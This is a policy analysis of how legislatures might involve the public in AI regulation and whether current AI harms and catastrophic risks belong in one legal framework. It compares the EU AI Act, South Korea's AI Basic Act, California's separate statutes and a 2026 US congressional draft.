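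Meta's forum in October 2023 was far larger, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports Stanford researchers' finding that most participants thought it acceptable for chatbots to be human-like and to use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that people knew about it. Participants' views of AI also became more positive, according to Stanford CDDRL. Meta sponsored the forum to inform its own products, so the results had no direct route into law, but a legislator could still use them as evidence for a duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine.

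*Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act, a statute covering algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. With samples this small, if you compare only the final answers, participants and controls have to differ by about nine points nationally, and about 18 in Colorado, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation is more precise.

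The statute changed in the meantime, but mainly through bargaining. Colorado's legislature had already delayed the law until June 2026 (Government Technology). In March, a working group that included the head of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a replacement, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Those negotiators would be affected by the result, and participants in a deliberative poll have no comparable power.

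California tried a more open method, letting any resident contribute to its online programme, Engaged California, from May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the strongest support as holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release. Because people chose to take part, the report can't be used to infer what Californians in general want. It is more useful for finding ideas and complaints that a pollster wouldn't have thought to ask about. The state has made only a weak commitment to use the recommendations, saying they will help guide policy.

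### Cost, framing and uptake

Bringing hundreds of people together for a weekend, paying them and hiring moderators is expensive, and few legislatures could do it for every bill. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that technology can make deliberation cheaper. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) had more than 1,500 Americans develop rules for how AI assistants should handle subjects such as medical advice, and used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement into clauses. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000, and 75% to 81% of the public supported the resulting rules.

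The cheaper, AI-assisted version may work less well than a full assembly, since much of the evidence that deliberation changes minds comes from face-to-face discussion. It also lets an AI system decide how to phrase what people agreed on, which is awkward when the subject is AI regulation. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such methods properly. For a single important statute, the cost of a full assembly is small compared with the harm from getting the law wrong.

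Organisers can also steer the outcome, because they choose the question, the briefing and the experts. Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether Meta should need a licence to release one. A later Stanford forum on AI agents, with 503 participants in the United States and India, had technology companies as partners, and Stanford FSI announced that Microsoft and DoorDash had joined. Their involvement gives the companies some influence over what people discuss, though it doesn't make the answers false. As a safeguard, organisers usually have opponents approve the briefing, then publish all of it. A legislature could go further by letting participants add their own questions and call their own experts.

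Governments often ignore what the public tells them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI risks, and found that much of what citizens said never reached policy. Deliberation is a stronger method than open comment, but *Democracy in Practice* (Lukensmeyer, 2026) also raises concerns about the accountability and representativeness of deliberative projects in three American places. It did find that people were willing to take part and to accept the outcome.

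Uptake was much better in Ireland, where parliament agreed in advance to consider a citizens' assembly's report. The assembly recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Few legislatures will promise to adopt recommendations they haven't seen, but they can promise to answer each one in writing by a fixed date and to hold the assembly while the bill is still a draft.

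### Whether the majority should decide about technical risk

Some people think public opinion shouldn't govern technical risk, even after deliberation. Stephen Breyer made the classic case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court. He argued that public alarm pushes Congress and regulators into spending enormous sums on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. One of his examples was a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The remaining dispute was over spending $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days, even though the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to set priorities across agencies.

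The psychologist Paul Slovic had given a different account of why the public and experts disagree. In *Perception of Risk* (1987) he reported that experts' ratings of a danger closely followed the number of people it killed each year. Laypeople also considered whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether those exposed to it had any choice, and whether it threatened future generations. These are reasons for caring about some deaths more than others, not mistakes about the death toll, and all three are relevant to advanced AI.

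The political theorist Robert Dahl made a similar argument about nuclear strategy in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He accepted that decisions about weapons needed technical knowledge, but said they also needed moral judgement about which risks were worth taking, and that specialists had no better claim to make that judgement than anyone else. He later proposed that randomly chosen groups of about a thousand citizens study difficult issues. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further, proposing a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity, be independent of both AI companies and national governments, and could slow AI's development. A worldwide assembly would answer the objection that a majority in one country, such as the US, can't consent to a catastrophe on everyone else's behalf, but it would have no government to enforce its decisions.

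Breyer's argument is strongest on questions of fact. If 80% of people believed that a model could design a pathogen and careful tests showed that it couldn't, the majority would be wrong and a law based on its belief would waste money. The argument is weaker for AI than for waste sites, because AI experts disagree widely about the largest risks and many of them work for the companies that a law would regulate. Majorities also have a weak claim to decide when the harm falls on someone else. Most people will never be wrongly matched to a suspect by facial recognition, and their willingness to accept that error shouldn't decide how the police treat the people who are.

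A legislator needs to know whether the public and the experts disagree about facts or about values, and deliberation can help to show which. Suppose voters want to block a model at a 10% chance of danger and experts would wait for 50%. If citizens come to accept the experts' threshold after reading the test results and questioning the experts, the disagreement came from a misunderstanding, and the legislator should use that threshold. If informed citizens still want 10%, they think a dangerous release is nine times as bad as a needless block. That is a judgment about values, which the experts' training does not entitle them to overrule.

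## Deciding whether both kinds of risk belong in one framework

Anyone drafting a comprehensive AI law has to decide whether a hiring tool that rejects women belongs in the same framework as a model that could help someone make a nerve agent. Large majorities want the government to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, but pollsters haven't asked whether the same rules should do both. A framework can contain several statutes, so legislators must decide whether to plan the duties, agencies and budgets for both kinds of risk together.

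### The case for keeping them apart

An investigator can study biased hiring software by comparing how it treated thousands of real applicants. There is no record of mass deaths caused by AI, so a regulator concerned with catastrophe has to rely on tests, near misses and expert judgement. A standard of proof that suits the hiring case could prevent regulators from acting on catastrophic risk until it is too late.

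The responsible parties also differ. An employer chooses to use a hiring tool and can stop using it, but only a developer can decide whether to release a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent.

The two kinds of risk also need different means of prevention. If rejected job applicants can sue, other employers have a reason to check their hiring software to avoid paying damages. But a company worth $10 billion that causes a $1 trillion catastrophe can pay for at most 1% of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. The law therefore has to make the company take precautions before a disaster happens.

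Researchers who study the two kinds of risk mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They classed papers on subjects such as loss of control as "safety" and those on subjects such as bias as "ethics", and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups.

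The 83% figure probably overstates the divide. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. The published percentages are consistent only if every author in the calculation belongs to one side, so Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded these mixed authors or assigned each to a side. Still, a legislative committee that takes all its witnesses from one group could easily hear nothing about the other kind of risk.

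### Whether catastrophic risk distracts institutions

The most contentious reason for separating the two kinds of risk is that catastrophic risk may draw money, expertise and regulators' attention away from people whom AI has already harmed. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among individuals who read headlines about catastrophic risk, but a regulator with a fixed budget can spend more on one kind of risk only by spending less on the other.

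Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the institutional argument into premises. According to the argument, talk of *existential risk*, which they take to mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
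- it helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislative proposals.

The argument also assumes that these effects distract institutions from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this argument. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so it helps to compare their evidence with the critics' best replies. Many of those replies come from Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates harm from automated systems.

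Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear of catastrophe. That explanation is more plausible than fear causing the investment.

The critics have a better case about AI safety funding. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to safety research on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Whether this left less money for other work depends on where it would otherwise have gone. A donor worried about extinction might have funded pandemic preparedness rather than lawyers in discrimination cases. Public spending on alignment research is more likely to take money from other work, because the same treasury also pays for consumer protection.

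Technology executives' wealth seems to explain their political access better than talk of catastrophe does. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with no stake in the companies. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives gained great influence over policy while playing down risks.

Müller and Spielkamp reply with an example of campaigners' influence. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's 2023 AI forums. This is good evidence that campaigners gained access to a senator, but not that they drew attention away from present harms, since the forums included sessions on jobs, elections and privacy.

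Müller and Spielkamp suspect that companies find extinction a convenient subject, because their profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and then profits would no longer matter. But OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, so they evidently thought that acting on catastrophic risk could be against their interests. A critic could answer that companies welcome talk of distant danger and object only to strict duties, but that would be a reason to write strict duties for both kinds of risk.

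Swoboda and colleagues point out that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. This evidence is now out of date, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom later signed SB 53.

The draft Great American AI Act, which would freeze state laws for three years, now gives the critics a stronger example. People could lose state protections in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk. But AI companies had been asking for uniform national rules for their own reasons, so the freeze looks more like a political bargain than a sign that legislators forgot about present harms.

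Even if all four effects were real, they would cause distraction only if attention to one risk reduced attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues say it often doesn't, but they accept some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic material from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Müller and Spielkamp's deepest objection concerns *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. A programme that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. If we also count 10^15 people who might live in the future, it saves a billion, which no programme against fraud could match. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that people who reason this way can't treat present harms as comparably important.

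This is a good objection to letting such calculations set a regulator's budget, but it isn't a reason to leave out catastrophic risk. On any view, 8,000 lives would be worth protecting, and a legislator can weigh them against other priorities.

### How much proof to demand

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency departments work this way when they investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless to avoid missing a heart attack. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that might kill everyone.

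The obvious worry is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point in general, but says the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle is a good answer to people who would exclude catastrophic risk until someone proves it is real, but a legislature can't use it to decide what share of the budget to spend on that risk.

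A legislature could also check whether attention to catastrophic risk is distracting from current harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents on how fully they covered each of 24 risks, using a scale of 1 to 3. Comparing the scores year by year would show whether discrimination received less coverage as loss of control received more. But the project's archive mostly excludes general laws that also apply to AI, and the scores don't measure enforcement.

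Staff numbers would be better evidence. Suppose an agency has 100 investigators working on consumer harms, and a new law also makes it responsible for frontier models. If the agency gets no more money and moves 30 investigators to the new work, only 70 are left to handle consumer complaints. If the legislature pays for 30 new investigators, all 100 can stay on consumer harms.

### Shared causes and remedies

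Opaque systems make both kinds of harm harder to prevent. An applicant can't easily find out why software rejected her, and a developer often can't explain why its model behaved dangerously. Roytburg and Miller note that ethics researchers study this problem as "transparency" and safety researchers as "interpretability". Both groups also study how people can reliably supervise complicated systems.

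Weak testing is another cause that both kinds of risk share, and commercial pressure makes it worse. A company rushing to release a model has less time to check it for bias or for the ability to help a terrorist.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field of AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They want people to judge each effort on its merits instead of drawing an arbitrary line between social and catastrophic harms. Some of the methods they describe already apply to both. Evaluators can test the same model for hate speech and for instructions on making dangerous chemicals, and developers can filter both out of the training data.

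Harding and Kirk-Giannini are mainly describing a field of research, which can be broader than a law because companies don't have to obey it. Evaluators may also need quite different tests and expertise for each kind of risk, since a bias audit won't show whether a model can design a pathogen.

### Present harms that build towards larger ones

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the *decisive* hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The standard example is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes the world's resources to do it.

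Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Unstable markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

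If this is a realistic danger, a law that treats fraud, surveillance and job loss as minor matters leaves out part of the catastrophic risk. But the example supports this less than it first appears to, because a law on catastrophic risk alone could cover both the cyberattack that blacks out three continents and the use of AI to engineer deadlier pathogens. The cyberattack would count as a catastrophe under California's law whatever had happened before it.

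Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic shows how fast harm can spread, but not that such harm would be irreversible, since societies recovered from it.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for early warning signs, though she accepts that the methods still need work. She gives no estimate of how likely an accumulative catastrophe is.

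Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments then fail to coordinate, and so they can't deal with existential threats. It is easy to overestimate how likely a long chain like this is. If each of the three steps has a one-in-five chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But there may be many such chains, and by Price's principle 0.8% is far too high to ignore.

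Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies rather than a single one. They would monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. This would make someone responsible for noticing when separate problems were adding up.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that AI systems can be *existential risk factors* without being anywhere near as intelligent as people. An existential risk factor might not itself destroy civilisation, but it makes a catastrophe more likely or people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example.

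The effect is easy to see with invented numbers:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the threat × chance that the response fails.

If a terrible pandemic has a 2% chance of occurring and governments have a 10% chance of failing to contain it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.2%. If AI-generated disinformation raises the chance of failure to 15%, the chance of catastrophe rises by half, to 0.3%, even though AI played no part in causing the pandemic.

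Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for such effects in information security and in the balance of power between states, companies and citizens. For example, rivalry over AI could make the United States and China less willing to cooperate and more likely to neglect safety. Large technology companies can also put pressure on governments, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a law that would make it pay for news.

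Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI might raise the risk, but they don't estimate by how much. They also deliberately say little about AI's benefits, which could include better pandemic responses. Their argument gives legislators a reason to consider disinformation and surveillance alongside catastrophic risk. It gives much less reason to include biased hiring software, which deserves a law because it harms applicants.

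### Proposals for cooperation

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two camps well before ChatGPT. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, describe one group that works on immediate problems such as privacy and bias, and another that works on less certain ones such as superhuman AI. They think it is a mistake to treat these concerns as unconnected. People worried about the long term should care about today's policies because they affect which choices are available later. If a law lets inspectors examine hiring software, for instance, that work could train people who later inspect much more dangerous systems. People who focus on present problems can learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

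Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, object to the labels themselves. They say that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions:

- how advanced the AI system is;
- how far in the future its effects lie;
- how certain those effects are;
- how extreme they would be.

How advanced an AI system is, how soon it causes harm, and how long the effects last can vary independently. For example, a simple system in use today could change what people expect of privacy for generations. The categories "current harms" and "catastrophic risk" can overlap because one refers to timing and the other to size. If a model now on sale helped someone kill a hundred people tomorrow, the deaths would belong in both.

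The labels also cause misunderstandings. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone recommend that people state the assumptions behind their priorities, both factual ones, such as how fast AI will progress, and moral ones, such as whether to help the worst-off first. A legislative hearing could usefully ask witnesses to do the same.

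Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, think the camps can cooperate even if they never agree on these assumptions. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent.

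They suggest several policies that both camps could support:

- norms that make researchers consider how others might misuse their work;
- international rules on military AI;
- measures against AI-enabled disinformation;
- limits on the use of AI to watch or manipulate citizens.

Two people can vote for the same clause limiting surveillance for different reasons. One might support it because surveillance violates people's rights now, while the other fears that a future dictatorship could use surveillance to stay in power forever.

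Stix and Maas also offer historical evidence that unity helps. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, whereas a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 made that field look hopelessly divided. These cases are suggestive, but three or four chosen examples can't show how often unity succeeds.

Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. The most serious weakness is that the parties may agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements about specific measures, such as certification with named safety tests.

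Even when both camps support a specific measure, they can disagree about how to divide its resources. Suppose both support independent audits, and the auditors have 1,000 hours for a particular model. Testing it properly for discrimination would take 700 hours, and testing whether it could help make a weapon would take 800. At least one camp has to accept a worse test, so their reasons for wanting audits now matter, because those reasons affect which test each camp would cut back.

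A legislature can settle this conflict openly, though not remove it, by setting a minimum budget for each kind of work. An agency then couldn't quietly abandon either one. A poll asking people to divide a regulator's hours among harms could help set those minimums.

### A test for what belongs together

Before including a harm in the law, a legislator can ask whether it shares a cause, a responsible party, a source of evidence or a remedy with the other harms.

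| | Biased hiring software | A chatbot that harms a child | A model that helps make a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Skewed training data or badly chosen criteria | Human-like design, weak safeguards and pressure to keep users talking | Dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards |
| Responsible party | The employer and the software's vendor | The company that offers the chatbot and the model's developer | The model's developer and the person making the weapon |
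| Evidence | Results for many applicants | Conversation records, complaints and tests before release | Tests before release and reports of attempted misuse |
| Remedy | Correcting the tool, reconsidering applicants and paying compensation | Better safeguards, age limits and withdrawing a faulty version | Better safeguards, tighter security and delaying or blocking release |

Having one thing in common isn't enough to put two risks in the same framework. Most AI systems are opaque, so if opacity as a shared cause were enough, almost any AI harm would qualify. Sharing a responsible party and a remedy should count most, because a legal duty requires a particular party to do a particular thing. If two harms share only a cause or a source of evidence, regulators may only need to exchange information.

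If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, the same developer can guard against both the chatbot's harms and the weapon. It can train the model to refuse both kinds of dangerous request, test it for both before release, and withdraw it if the safeguards fail. The same legal duties to test models and report incidents could therefore cover both risks.

But the chatbot also needs its own rules. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains that fluent, emotional language leads people to treat a chatbot as a friend, and that knowing it is a program may not prevent this. A small company could create that attachment with a model well below the legal threshold for a frontier model. So a duty to protect children has to apply to whoever offers them the chatbot, regardless of how much computation went into it.

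Computing thresholds can also miss AI systems capable of designing weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. A law covering only frontier models might not apply to a specialised tool like this.

Biased hiring software has very little in common with the weapon. If a tool accepts 30% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, the employer can discover this from its own records, stop using the tool and compensate the women. Software that decides on loans or tenancies is much more like hiring software on all four questions. A comprehensive framework should include hiring software, but with separate duties and separate funding that the regulator can't move to work on frontier models.

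The answer changes if the employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. The model's developer then shares some of the responsibility, and it could check for both bias and help with weapons in the same round of testing. The employer would still have to examine the results for its own applicants, because the developer can't know who applied or what the job required.

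## Choosing between one law and several

A legislature that wants to cover both current harms and catastrophic risk has to decide whether to pass one law or several. The European Union and South Korea each passed a single act. California passed separate laws for separate harms. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan started with one very broad draft and seven weeks later introduced only part of it as a bill. The choice affects whether a dispute over hiring software can delay a rule about weapons, and how many laws a small company has to read.

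### One act with tiers: the European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for, and the duties get heavier as the use gets more dangerous.

The act bans some uses of AI outright. A company may not sell AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. The act also bans "social scoring" of citizens, building face databases by scraping the internet, and reading people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim.

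High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers must assess the risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The category also includes AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift.

Transparency duties are lighter and apply more widely. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it's obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has to disclose that it is artificial.

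The act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their developers must publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the act presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and developers can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose one.

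National authorities supervise most uses of AI, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July gave the AI Office sole authority over AI systems that run on the same company's own model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one company made both a chatbot and its underlying model, the AI Office will therefore usually supervise both.

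Fines for banned uses of AI can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and fines for most other violations can reach €15 million or 3%. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower figure for small ones. For breaking a duty for high-risk AI, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €300,000.

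### What applies in December 2026

The EU planned to phase the act in over three years, but fell behind. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the regulation that amended the act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Without standards, companies couldn't easily tell how to comply.

| Part of the act | Original start | Position on 5 December 2026 |
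|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | In force, with two new bans since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | In force; content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and loans | 2 August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
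| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They apply to tools made for that purpose, and to general image generators if such output is foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

The delay will have effects long after 2027. Orrick notes that a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A vendor could start selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged, and never have to comply. Systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. The original act had the same exemption, but the delay extends it to another sixteen months of products.

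The best argument for the EU's structure is its coverage, which CSIS found to include more models, risks and harms than any current American state law. The separate start dates also worked, since the bans and the duties on powerful models took effect while the high-risk rules were still pending.

The most serious criticism is that the delayed rules are the ones that would help people AI already harms in ordinary life. If biased software rejects a woman for a job in December 2026, she can rely on older discrimination and privacy laws, but not on the AI Act's high-risk duties. But a separate hiring law might not have helped her either, because it could have depended on the same unfinished standards and been delayed too.

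Reopening a single act also lets lobbyists and legislators bargain over everything in it. The July amendments replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. But the same package included the ban on "nudifying" apps, which might have taken much longer as a separate bill.

### South Korea's lighter single act

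South Korea's National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's act, it covers both everyday uses and the most powerful models in one statute. It also promotes the industry by supporting research and data centres.

Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output. "High-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring, lending and medical care, requires risk management, human supervision and a way to explain results. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks and set up a system for handling incidents. When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the conditions for these duties to apply.

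South Korea's act bans nothing outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. This allowed South Korea to avoid the EU's delay and start on time, while giving companies time to learn the rules, which small ones need most. But $20,000 is too little to change what a large developer does, so the act depends on companies caring about their reputation or expecting tougher penalties later.

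### Separate statutes: California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 is one of several California AI laws. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

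Another law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. For hiring, California relied mainly on its existing ban on employment discrimination. Regulations in effect since October 2025 specify how that ban applies to automated decisions.

These laws can succeed or fail separately. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. That October he also vetoed a bill that would have required human review when employers used AI to discipline or dismiss workers, but neither veto affected SB 53.

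New York and Illinois also regulate AI through separate laws. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models, and another law covers companion chatbots. Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in employment and a frontier bill, SB 315, which also requires outside audits. Both states' frontier laws require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual fifteen days, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

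A legislature that passes separate laws can fit each one to its subject. SB 243 lets a grieving family sue a chatbot company, without requiring courts to decide what a private lawsuit over a poor safety framework would involve. Legislators can also act first on the harm they understand best.

But when laws are passed separately, nobody has to check what they leave uncovered. Neither SB 53 nor SB 243 gives a worker fired on a computer's recommendation the right to human review, and the bill that would have done so failed. Separate laws can also require little. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI risk, points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more under that law.

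### A broad draft that Congress's sponsors divided

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 had four titles, which Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- **Frontier AI.** Large developers would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get a basis in statute and up to $100 million a year for three years. This title also raised penalties for AI-assisted fraud and displaced state laws on developing AI models.
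- **Workers.** Employers would have to disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate how many of the lost jobs were due to it. The Labor Department would publish employment forecasts for at least fifteen occupations sensitive to AI.
- **Cybersecurity.** Companies could go on sharing information about threats without breaking competition law, and maintainers of important free software could get grants.
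- **Research and international cooperation.** This title ranged from shared computing for researchers to a review of liquid cooling in data centres.

Despite its length, the draft wasn't comprehensive. It set strict duties for catastrophic risk but addressed most current harms through studies, statistics and notices. It had no rules on biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Trahan called the scope "deliberately narrow" and said the country also needed a privacy law. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) advised that most companies using AI in daily operations would not have to meet the frontier requirements.

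Nearly every organised group disliked something in the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the leaders of two unions, for teachers and flight attendants, gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry. Public Citizen's J.B. Branch said that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper". Roll Call reports that NetChoice, an industry group, liked the education and workforce provisions but feared that audits would expose trade secrets. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft couldn't serve as the basis for productive dialogue. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements.

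Bullock made the most useful objection about structure. He thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good because it displaced state laws on subjects for which it offered no replacement. Texas, for instance, bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override that ban. He would have accepted federal rules on catastrophic risk that replaced only state rules on catastrophic risk.

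On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions alone, as the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes the act as an updated version of the draft's "Commerce-focused portions", with narrower effects on state law. The phrase "Commerce-focused" suggests that one reason for the split was to involve fewer committees, since the House sends a bill to every committee with authority over part of it. The draft amended fraud statutes, the law on layoff notices and a cybersecurity law, which would normally involve the committees on the judiciary, education and the workforce, and homeland security. The FRONTIER Act went to only two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

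Other parts of the draft were already moving separately. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill on the standards center in late June. Political prospects probably mattered too. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, quotes Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, as saying Congress needed a bill that could "actually pass".

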